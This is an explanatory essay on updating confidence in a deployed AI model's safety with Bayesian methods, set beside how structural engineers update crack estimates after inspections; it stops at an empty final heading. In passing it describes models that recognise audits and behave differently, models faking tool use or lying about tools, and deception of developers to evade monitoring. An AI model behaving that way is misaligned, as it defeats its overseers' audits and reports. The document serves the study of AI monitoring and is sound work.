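# Updating confidence in a deployed AI model's safety as monitoring data accumulates

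## What does it mean to be confident that a deployed AI model is safe?

When a company releases an AI model, its evidence about the model's safety comes from tests. After release, more evidence accumulates from usage counts, outputs flagged by automated filters, complaints, reports of harm, and later examinations. Bayesian updating can combine the two. An assessor estimates how often the model fails and how uncertain that estimate is, then revises both by a fixed rule as records come in. Structural engineers revise their safety estimates for bridges and offshore platforms this way after an inspection, and risk analysts at nuclear plants do the same for turbines and other equipment.

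Tests before release cannot establish on their own that a deployed model is safe. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs each time. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently with customers. Rao and colleagues also found that the methods and even the vocabulary for monitoring deployed systems remain unsettled, so a few terms need defining first.

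### A claim that data can count against

No record of use could confirm or refute the bare statement that a model is safe. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A claim about safety in use also needs a unit of exposure, such as a session, and a limit on the failure rate, because it concerns how often something happens. For example, a usable claim about a coding assistant that can change files on a user's computer would be that it deletes files without authorisation in fewer than one session per million when paying customers run the current version with its permission checks on.

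A failure is an event of a stated kind and severity that counts against the model's safety. The assessor has to define it before looking at the data, since afterwards it is tempting to argue an awkward event out of the count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing legal definitions, which disagree. The European Union's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" largely for harm that has occurred, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has yet been harmed. The same event could therefore count under one definition but not the other. The paper also lists as an open problem whether a recurring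 failure is one incident or many, so an assessor who wants to calculate a failure rate has to choose one way of counting and use it throughout.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls (each a single use of other software by a model) as possible units, and their analysis of self-driving tests on California's public roads shows why failures should be counted per unit of exposure. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies in the data but the lowest rate, because its cars had driven much further. Its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, against 0.593 for Zoox. For a language model, the equivalent of mileage has to come from usage logs, and *Audit Trails for Accountability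 in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that these show when a model was in use, at what scale and under which form of deployment.

The limit may be much lower for more severe failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a limit below one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more. No monitoring record could test such a limit directly, because that would take millions of years of exposure. Usage data are most informative about rare failures that are still far more frequent than this, so an argument about catastrophe has to rely on other evidence.

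A claim of this form also covers only the failures that somebody thought to name. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) responds to the same complaint about a study of nuclear reactor safety by adding a category of "other" scenarios and estimating its rate like any other. This includes unknown failures in the total risk, but the estimate may be unreliable because the only evidence for it is that no such scenario has yet occurred.

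### The rate and the belief about the rate

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and nobody can observe it directly. One incident in three million sessions is compatible with a true rate of one in three million, but also with a rate several times higher and some good luck. Kaplan and Garrick used separate words for the unknown quantity and the belief about it. Frequency is a number that can be measured, at least in principle: the average number of failures per year if the same plant ran for millions of years. Probability is a measure of somebody's state of knowledge, and they defined its scale using a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. Giving a statement a probability of 0.632 means being as sure of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less.

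Both ideas appear in a sentence such as "there is a 90% probability that the failure rate is below one per million sessions". The failure rate depends on the model and how people use it, and the 90% is the assessor's degree of belief about that rate. Another month without recorded failures can raise the assessor's probability without changing the rate, whereas a repair to the permission checks can lower the rate before there is enough data to show it. Confidence that a model is safe is therefore the probability an assessor assigns to the failure rate being below the limit.

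A probability that describes someone's state of mind may seem too subjective a basis for decisions about a product used by millions. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, reply that personality has no influence on the probability, because two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same one. This seems optimistic for AI models, where assessors seldom share the same background and have no agreed way of turning it into numbers. A more modest practical benefit of the method is that each assessor has to write down a starting belief, which others can then challenge.

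### The evidence after release

Usage counts measure exposure, and automated flags identify possible failures. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers run fast classifiers over inputs and outputs as they occur, pass flagged interactions to slower, more thorough classifiers, and periodically search stored logs for patterns the fast ones miss. A flag may be a false alarm, so someone has to check whether a failure occurred. An incident is a failure that someone has observed and recorded. User reports catch some of what the automated layers miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. All of this is monitoring, the continuous observation of a model in use. An audit is a deliberate examination of the deployed model at a chosen time, and it can find a weakness that has not yet led to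 an incident.

Incidents are thus only the failures that somebody saw, and others may have gone unnoticed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists other reasons a record might contain no harm: little use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting, or chance.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the coding assistant, the scope would be paying customers with the permission checks on, and the objective would be a rate below one per million. The evidence would include test results and the incident record, and the argument would explain why that evidence supports the objective. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. Buhl and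 colleagues recommend that developers keep revising the case after release. For example, if the case assumes that a safeguard stops a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes field data among the kinds of evidence that a safety case can use. It also points out that a supplier may update a model without telling the firms that build products on it, so that the configuration described in a firm's safety case no longer exists. Critics have long complained that safety cases can create false assurance. Stating an explicit failure rate does not remove this risk, but it gives reviewers something they can check in place of phrases like "the record since release has been good".

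### Bayes' rule for a failure rate

The prior is the probability distribution that states what the assessor believes about the failure rate before new data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the rate. The posterior is the prior after revision by the data, and Bayes' rule is the recipe for that revision. In words: take each possible value of the rate, multiply its prior probability by the probability that the data would have had if that value were the true one, and rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols, with λ for the failure rate and E for the evidence:

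p(λ | E) = p(λ) × p(E | λ) / p(E)

The denominator p(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all values of λ, and it does the rescaling.

For rare failures the usual likelihood is the Poisson distribution. If failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly k of them in an amount of exposure T is

P(k | λ, T) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

The probability of seeing exactly one failure in three million sessions is 37% if the true rate is one in three million, and 1.5% if the true rate is two in a million. Seeing exactly one failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 25.

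The convenient prior to go with it is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. Two numbers, a and b, fix the curve. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) describes the division of labour: the Poisson distribution covers the randomness with which failures occur, and the gamma distribution covers the uncertainty about their rate. (That paper, like many others, specifies the curve by 1/b in place of b, which is worth checking before borrowing anyone's figures.)

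Multiplying the gamma prior by the Poisson likelihood gives a curve proportional to λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution. The whole update comes down to two additions:

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + T)

Updating adds the number of new incidents to *a* and the amount of new exposure to *b*, so the prior works like an earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure.

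This simple model assumes that failures arrive independently at a constant rate, and they often do not. Once a user publishes a trick for defeating a safeguard, others copy it and the failures come in clusters. Even the disengagements in California varied more than a Poisson model allows. In the fits by Pan and colleagues, the variance of the monthly counts was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, another of the four companies. With data like these, the simple model's posterior is too narrow, which makes the assessor more certain than the data justify. Richer models can account for the extra variation, but they take more computation. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of incidents involving language models, allowed for both extra variation and errors by the classifier that counted the incidents,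 and used 16,000 simulated draws to estimate the posterior.

### One incident in three million sessions

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant measures exposure in millions of sessions and starts from a Gamma(2, 1) prior. The prior mean is 2 unauthorised deletions per million sessions, with 90% of the probability between about 0.4 and 4.7. Over the next 3 million sessions, the developer records one such deletion. If we assume for now that monitoring catches every failure, the posterior is Gamma(2 + 1, 1 + 3), or Gamma(3, 4), with a mean of 3/4, or 0.75 per million sessions.

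The raw rate in the new data is 0.33 per million. The posterior mean lies three quarters of the way from the prior mean to that figure, because the new data make up three million of the four million sessions in the combined total. Updating in stages gives the same posterior. If the incident occurred in the first million sessions and the developer updated after those sessions, the estimate would move to Gamma(3, 2), with mean 1.5. Two million more sessions without an incident would then bring it to Gamma(3, 4).

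The mean alone is not enough for a decision, because the safety claim is about whether the rate exceeds a limit. The posterior also gives the probability that the rate exceeds any chosen limit, which is the share of the area under the curve to the right of that limit.

| | Prior, Gamma(2, 1) | Posterior, Gamma(3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million sessions | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 0.5 per million | 91% | 68% |
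| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 per million | 74% | 24% |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million | 41% | 1.4% |

At a limit of one per million, confidence in the claim has risen from 26% to 76%. The mean of 0.75 is under the limit, but the true rate still has about a one in four chance of being over it. A developer who starts from the same prior and records 28 incidents in 39 million sessions has a posterior of Gamma(30, 40). Its mean is also 0.75, but the probability of a rate above one per million is only about 4%. This developer has much better grounds for confidence, despite having recorded 28 times as many incidents.

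### Continue, look harder or roll back

Kaplan and Garrick maintain that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the costs and benefits of the available options. For a deployed model, the options are broadly to continue, to investigate further, or to roll back, which means withdrawing a model or feature and returning to an earlier version. If the limit for the coding assistant were two per million, a 1.4% probability of exceeding it would in most settings support continuing. If the limit were one per million, the probability would be an uncomfortable 24%, but much of the problem is that the posterior is wide, and more evidence would narrow it. The developer might commission an audit or have people review a larger share of the flags. Rolling back makes sense once the expected harm from waiting outweighs what users lose by going back, and the probability at which that happens depends on how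 bad the failure is.

The earlier version has a failure rate too. Kaplan and Garrick made this point about nuclear reactors, arguing that any proposed alternative needs its own risk analysis, which would have the same gaps. A 24% chance that the new assistant exceeds its limit is a poor reason to restore the old one if the old one deleted more files.

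## How do structural engineers revise a safety estimate after an inspection?

The developer of the coding assistant could revise its estimate by counting failures, because even a rare failure occurs occasionally in millions of sessions. An engineer responsible for one offshore platform has no collapses to count and cannot wait for one. Instead, the engineer looks for the damage that comes before a collapse, usually cracks in the welds, and enters the findings into a mathematical model of how such damage leads to failure. The engineer still uses Bayes' rule to revise the estimate, but the unknown is now the physical condition of the structure.

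### The limit state and the reliability index

Engineers start by defining failure mathematically. They list the uncertain quantities, such as loads, material strengths and crack sizes, as X, and write a limit state function g(X) that is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. In the simplest case, g is strength minus load. For a growing crack, g is the critical crack size, at which the part breaks, minus the current crack size.

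The probability of failure, p, is the total probability of all the combinations of loads, strengths and crack sizes for which g(X) ≤ 0:

p = Pr(g(X) ≤ 0)

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* that this probability seldom has an exact formula. The simplest way to estimate it is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws many imaginary structures from the probability distributions of X, evaluates g for each, and calculates the share that fail. If failure is very rare, this takes an enormous number of draws, so engineers have developed faster approximations.

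Small probabilities are awkward to compare, and engineers often restate them as a reliability index:

β = −Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a position on that curve. When g has a normal distribution, β is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero. Suppose a beam's strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 3, its load has mean 35 and standard deviation 4, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Then g has mean 15 and standard deviation 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so β is 3 and p is about 0.135%. An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 2.3%, and an index of 4 to about 0.003%. Jeon and colleagues describe the idea as deeply embedded in modern design codes around the world.

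### How a fatigue crack grows

Repeated loading can break a part that would easily survive any one of the loads, a process called fatigue. *Reliability Analysis of Fatigue-Sensitive Aircraft Structures Under Random Loading and Periodic Inspection* (Yang and Trapp, 1974) divides fatigue into stages: a crack forms, it lengthens with each cycle of loading, and the part weakens until the load from a gust exceeds its remaining strength.

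The usual model of the lengthening is Paris' law. Write *a* for the crack size, *n* for the number of load cycles, ΔS for the range of stress within a cycle, and C and m for two constants of the material. Then

da/dn = C × (ΔS × √(πa))^m

A crack grows faster as it gets longer, and its growth rate is very sensitive to stress. Straub (2013), in *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods*, gives an example with an average initial crack of 1 mm, a critical size of 50 mm, an average stress range of 60 newtons per square millimetre, 100,000 cycles a year and an exponent of m = 3.5 in Paris' law. At those values, the law predicts that the crack will grow to only about 1.13 mm in twenty years. With twice the stress range, it would reach about 2.5 mm after ten years and 6 mm after fifteen, and would pass 50 mm before the end of the twentieth year. Over the whole range of possible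 stresses and initial cracks, Straub calculated a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 for the first five years and 380 in 100,000 for the last five.

The engineer does not know which of these histories a particular weld is following. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, note that deterioration is only partly predictable, mainly because production, environment and material properties vary. An inspection reduces this uncertainty because the crack's present size depends on the initial flaw and the stress since then. If an inspector finds no crack after fifteen years, a high stress range becomes less probable, which improves both the estimate of the weld's present condition and the forecast for the next five years.

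### Clean results and measurements

Straub (2011), in *Reliability updating with equality information*, distinguishes two kinds of inspection result, because they need different mathematics. Inequality information places some quantity on one side of a boundary. Examples are "the deformation is larger than the threshold" and "no defect found", which an engineer can read as the statement that any crack is smaller than the smallest one the inspector would have noticed. Such a result, Z, has a probability above zero, so the engineer can use the ordinary definition of conditional probability, with F for failure:

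Pr(F | Z) = Pr(F ∩ Z) / Pr(Z)

The revised probability of failure is the probability that the structure fails and the inspection gives the observed result, divided by the probability of that result whether or not the structure fails. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the engineer discards every simulated structure that contradicts the inspection result and calculates the fraction of the remaining structures that fail.

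Equality information fixes a value, as when an instrument measures a crack as 3 mm long. A continuous quantity has zero probability of taking any one exact value, so the formula above would give zero divided by zero. The engineer uses a likelihood instead. For each possible state x of the structure, it gives the relative probability of the reading, allowing for the instrument's error. If f is the probability density of that error, then

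L(x) = f(measured size − size predicted from x)

The simulation now weights each imaginary structure by its likelihood, so those that predict a crack close to 3 mm count most. Straub's 2011 paper introduced a way to turn a measurement into an equivalent inequality, which keeps each imaginary structure in the sample with a probability proportional to its likelihood. Engineers can then process measurements with the software they already use for inequalities.

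In one of Straub's examples, a part carries a load of exactly 2.0, and its uncertain strength averages about 8.9. Its probability of failure is 0.008 (a reliability index of 2.41). An engineer then measures the strength as 6.0, with a standard error of 1. Although this reading is well below average, the failure probability falls to about 4 in a million (an index of 4.49). Almost all the danger came from the small chance that the strength was below 2, and a reading of 6 makes that very improbable.

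A precise measurement can still leave the forecast uncertain. In Straub's fatigue example, a 6 mm crack in year five could have started large and grown slowly under low stress, or started small and grown quickly under high stress. Its future growth would be very different in each case. Two exact measurements at different times would determine both the initial size and the stress, if the growth law is right.

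### A worked example

Suppose an engineer gives a weld a 0.05 probability of containing a critical crack, meaning one large enough to count as failure. An inspector would find such a crack with probability 0.9 and never raises a false alarm. The inspector finds nothing. Davidson (1973), in *Reliability After Inspection*, derived the formula for this situation at NASA's Langley Research Center, and the calculation needs only two products:

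- cracked, and the inspector misses it: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- sound, and the inspector passes it: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The probability of a clean result is the sum, 0.955. The probability of a critical crack given that result is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.0052. The matching reliability index rises from 1.64 to 2.56. Among a thousand such welds, about 50 would have a critical crack. The inspector would catch 45 of those and pass the other 955 welds, including 5 with a critical crack.

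The detection probability of 0.9 must also be estimated. Davidson suggested having inspectors examine pieces with known flaws, without telling them where the flaws are. If they find 45 of 50 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection probability runs from 0.78 to 0.97, and Davidson advised a cautious analyst to use 0.78. The probability of a flaw after the same clean inspection is then 0.011, more than twice as high as with 0.9.

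False alarms matter much less for a clean result. If inspectors detect 90% of real cracks and wrongly report a crack in 2% of sound welds, the rate Davidson used in his charts, the probability of a crack after a clean inspection is still only 0.0053. A positive result becomes much weaker evidence, though, because only about 70% of reported cracks would be real.

A single detection probability also omits the effect of crack size. Yang and Trapp multiplied the probability that inspectors examine the right place by the probability that they notice a crack of a given length. In their numerical example, inspectors always examine the right place, but they never see a crack shorter than 0.02 inches, find a one-inch crack about 87% of the time, and always find one longer than 2 inches. An inspector may therefore miss a small crack that later becomes dangerous. For this reason, Davidson's companion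 paper, *Reliability and structural integrity*, used Bayes' theorem and also accounted for the growth of undiscovered cracks between inspections.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the weld had started with a 50% chance of containing a critical crack, the same clean inspection would have left a 9% chance. Davidson concluded that nothing improves an inspected part's reliability more than building it well.

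### Why one weld is evidence about another

A large structure has too many welds to inspect them all. Straub and Faber (2005), in *Risk based inspection planning for structural systems*, call the places where damage may develop hot spots, and explain that their conditions are related because they share causes. For example, all the welds on a platform are exposed to the same sea, and welds from one production series may share the same poor workmanship. Other influences can differ between hot spots. Two joints of different shapes concentrate stress differently, and an engineer's error about one shape need not apply to the other. Straub and Faber recommend modelling the shared causes explicitly, because a single correlation coefficient loses some of this information and hides the assumptions behind it.

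Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole batch of welds is bad. Each weld has a 41% chance of a critical crack in a bad batch and a 1% chance in a good one. Any single weld then has a 5% chance of a critical crack, as in the worked example. The inspector examines weld A, again with a detection probability of 0.9 and no false alarms, and nobody examines weld B.

| Evidence from the inspected welds | Chance of a critical crack in weld B, shared batch | Chance if the engineer assumes independence |
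|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Weld A is clean | 3.6% | 5% |
| Weld A has a critical crack | 34% | 5% |
| Ten other welds are all clean | 1.05% | 5% |

An engineer who assumes independence learns nothing about weld B from any of these results. This mistake is most serious for the cracked weld, because one crack makes it probable that the whole batch is bad. Ten clean results make it almost certain that the batch is good, but weld B still has its own 1% chance of a crack, which only inspecting weld B can reduce.

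Assuming independence also overstates how much safety backup parts add. If a structure can survive losing either weld but not both, an engineer who assumes independence puts the chance of two critical cracks at 0.25%. Accounting for the shared batch raises it to 1.7%, nearly seven times as high. Straub and Faber give the example of ships, which can usually tolerate one failed hot spot but have collapsed when several failed together or a crack ran through several.

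Straub and Faber show that planners who make the same assumption and treat hot spots separately always start with less inspection than is optimal, because they ignore what each inspection would reveal about the other hot spots. For a pipeline with a hundred very reliable sections, they might plan no inspections at all. Working out how much that extra knowledge is worth requires a value-of-information calculation. Straub and Faber also propose installing deliberately weak hot spots that are easy to reach and don't affect the structure's strength, to give early warning about the others.

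In one calculation, an uninspected weld initially had a calculated fatigue life of three times the structure's service life. After inspectors had examined twenty related welds, the updated ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 6.3, depending on what they found. The calculation assumed that all the welds had exactly the same stress range, which is about the most favourable assumption for learning about one weld from others. An example in *Risk Based Inspection Planning of Ageing Structures* indicates that the uncertain properties of two components must be highly correlated before inspecting one reveals much about the other. There is little evidence of how strong these correlations actually are, even for steel. Straub and Faber found few published studies and expected engineers to rely on estimates in most applications.

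### From flawed metal to offshore platforms

Wilson Tang, a civil engineer, described in 1973 how to update a probabilistic model of flaws with inspection results. The following year, Yang and Trapp applied similar reasoning to aircraft, adding crack growth, repairs and periodic inspections. Assuming that aircraft fail independently, they calculated the probability of a first failure in a fleet of M aircraft as 1 − (1 − P)^M, where P is the probability of failure for one aircraft. *Bayesian Updating of Aircraft Risk Assessments Using Results of Inspection*, a later paper, allows for shared causes, so a crack found in one aircraft significantly raises the calculated risk for the others, and the operator has to decide which of them to ground for inspection.

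According to Straub and Faber, Yang and Trapp's formulas were quick to compute but hard to adapt to other models of deterioration or inspection. That changed in the mid-1980s, when structural reliability analysis let engineers update the probability of any event they could describe with limit state functions. Researchers then developed inspection planning mainly for offshore structures subject to fatigue and reported the first applications in the early 1990s.

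The calculations were still so demanding that few industrial projects used them. Engineers later began to prepare inspection plans in advance for a range of typical hot spots and to interpolate between them for a particular structure. Straub and Faber estimated that this cut computing time by a factor of about ten thousand, from hours or days to seconds. Finding the best plan for a whole structure with dependent parts was still not feasible in 2005, and they recommended an approximate procedure. Bismut and Straub were still working on this problem in 2021, using simple decision rules that engineers re-optimise as results come in.

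### Counterparts in a deployed AI model

Like a limit state, the definition of failure in a claim about an AI model separates failures from other outcomes. The other parts of the method also have approximate counterparts.

| Steel structure | Deployed AI model | Example for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | A weakness in the model or its safeguards that may not yet have caused a failure | A form of request that gets past the permission checks |
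| Load | The amount and kind of use, including deliberate attack | Long sessions in which users ask for large clean-ups of old files |
| Inspection | An audit of the deployed model | Testers search for requests that lead to unauthorised deletion |
| Repair | Retraining, a new filter, or tighter permissions | The developer requires confirmation before every deletion |
| Welds with a shared cause | Tasks or products that depend on the same model, training data or safeguards | Deleting files and overwriting them both rely on one permission check |

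Dependence may be the most useful idea to carry over to AI models. Every customer on the same version of the coding assistant uses the same underlying model, so a weakness that an auditor finds in one account probably exists in all of them. A developer who discovers that the permission check fails for deletion should also become less confident that it works for overwriting, even if no overwriting incident has been recorded. The size of that reduction is a matter of judgement, as it often is for welds.

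AI developers have no equivalent of Paris' law. Bismut and Straub assume that the analyst has a model of how the structure deteriorates, which lets an engineer use a crack measurement from year five to make a forecast for year fifteen. An unchanged AI model does not wear out as steel does, but its failure rate can jump overnight if somebody publishes a way around a safeguard. No known equation predicts when that will happen from the results of the last audit. Even structural engineers do not fully trust their equations. In Yang and Trapp's example, inspections in the first 5,000 flight hours barely improved the fleet's calculated reliability, but Yang and Trapp still recommended early inspection because it might expose a design fault or an effect, such as corrosion, that the analysis had underestimated.

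A deployed AI model also changes more than a platform does. A platform remains largely the same structure for decades, and analysts can make simple assumptions about repairs. Straub, for instance, assumes that a repaired part has a new initial crack, drawn from the same distribution as the original one and independent of it. An AI developer may replace the whole model within months, or retrain it to fix one weakness and alter its behaviour on unrelated tasks. An audit of the old version is then evidence about a system that customers no longer use. Lee and colleagues warned that a firm building on a supplier's model may not know that the model has changed.

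Finally, inspecting a weld does not change its condition, but Rao and colleagues reported that some AI models have detected that they were being tested. A developer can plant weaknesses in a test copy of the model and count how many the auditors find, much as Davidson proposed for flawed parts, but the resulting detection probability applies to the deployed model only if it behaves in an audit as it does with customers. Suppose auditors would normally find a critical weakness with probability 0.9, but a model that has one behaves well in half of all audits because it recognises them. The detection probability drops to 0.45, and a clean audit lowers a prior of 5% to only 2.8%, compared with 0.52% for the weld. If such a model recognised every audit, a clean result would leave the probability at 5%.

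## How safe should a model be assumed to be on the day of release?

As with the weld, the estimate for a deployed model depends heavily on the starting figure. AI developers have no crack-growth model to calculate that figure from, but they usually have a record of how a similar product behaved in millions of conversations. The simplest prior for a new model is the failure rate of the model it replaces.

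That prior is wrong whenever the new model behaves differently, and tests before release should reveal such differences. But most of these tests are poorly suited to estimating rates. Developers pick prompts that are difficult or have caused trouble before, so a 10% failure rate on them cannot be converted into the failure rate among ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran the new model on ordinary conversations instead.

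### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
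4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and count how often each occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step makes the method valuable for setting priors, because it builds a record of how wrong the forecasts have been.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to invented tool results, and had a GPT-5 model grade the replies. They measured exposure in replies, or turns. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so a prior built from these rates applies only to the remaining kinds of use.

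The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and new ones on 20 April, after improving the simulation. Customers were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team compared the simulation with two other methods. One was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour and covers nine categories of disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its prompts drew no violations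 from any of the models and so predicted no direction. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The other baseline was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did not outperform this baseline overall. Its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether it was better gave a p-value of 0.66. An earlier version of the analysis had looked more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20) because someone had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7.

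A few common categories had the most effect on the score. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 322. The old rate was a much better guess. For lying about tools, the simulation predicted 198 and the actual rate was 207, while the old rate was 65.

The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where it did not. The developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so it makes sense to look at both estimates and to be less certain of either when they differ greatly.

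### Errors in the simulation and errors in the sample

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations sampled from its own deployment. Apart from chance, any gap between that result and the production rate must come from the simulated environment. The gap between GPT-5.4's results on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's measures the effect of using different conversations.

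The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves customers. This is encouraging because the software, unlike what customers will ask, is under the developer's control.

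The environment of an agent such as the coding assistant is harder to reproduce. The agent's behaviour depends on files and network services that have changed since the original session, and a developer can't let an untested model delete real files to see how often it does so. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions of coding work by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

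In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn that ratio into a prior, an assessor would also need Sol's rate in real use.

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. Outside auditors rarely have access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider's prior should therefore be wider than the developer's.

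### How wide the prior should be

The simulation's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Suppose a developer had used this forecast as a prior, measuring exposure in units of 100,000 turns. If the simulation had covered a million turns and found 17 cases, an obvious choice would be Gamma(17, 10), which has a mean of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. This counts simulated turns as real ones. A more cautious developer might choose Gamma(1.7, 1), which has the same mean but gives the simulation a tenth of the weight.

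At the actual rate, a million real turns would produce 352 cases. The Gamma(17, 10) prior would then give a posterior of Gamma(369, 20), with a mean of about 18 and a 90% interval from 17 to 20. The developer would be almost certain of a figure about half the true one. The cautious prior, Gamma(1.7, 1), would give Gamma(353.7, 11), with a mean of about 32. Bringing the posterior mean within 10% of the true rate would take about 8.5 million turns with the first prior, but only 850,000 with the cautious one.

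Simulating more turns would have made this problem worse. A larger simulation reduces the random error in the count but not the difference between the simulation and the real product, and a developer who sets the prior's width from the simulation's size ignores that difference. Past forecast errors include both. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so about half of the forecasts were closer than that. Gamma(17, 10) is far too narrow, because it puts about 90% of its probability within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. Gamma(3, 1.76) has the same mean and puts half of its probability there, as the record suggests.

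Even that prior gives almost no probability to an error as large as the one for calculator hacking. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 19 were within a factor of about 3.6, while the one for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. No single gamma curve fits this record well. A mixture fits better, with 95% of the weight on Gamma(3, 1.76) and 5% on a much wider curve, such as Gamma(1, 0.05), which has a mean of 20, to allow for the simulation being badly wrong. Bayes' rule updates each curve as before and shifts weight towards the one that predicted the data better.

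| Prior | Mean rate before release | Mean after 100,000 turns (35 cases) | Mean after 1 million turns (352 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(17, 10) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Gamma(3, 1.76) | 1.7 | 14 | 30 |
| Gamma(1.7, 1) | 1.7 | 18 | 32 |
| Mixture, 95% and 5% | 2.6 | 34 | 35 |

With the mixture, the developer would have discovered the problem within the first 100,000 turns. The drawback is less confidence on the day of release. The chance that the rate exceeds 10 per 100,000 turns is 3% under the mixture, compared with about four in a million under Gamma(3, 1.76) alone. The 3% seems more realistic for a method that has already missed by a factor of 21. The 5% weight is a rough guess based on a single miss in 20 forecasts, so the developer should revise it after each release. A developer with no record of forecasts may be able to defend only part of a prior, such as its mean.

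### Failures too rare to appear in a simulation

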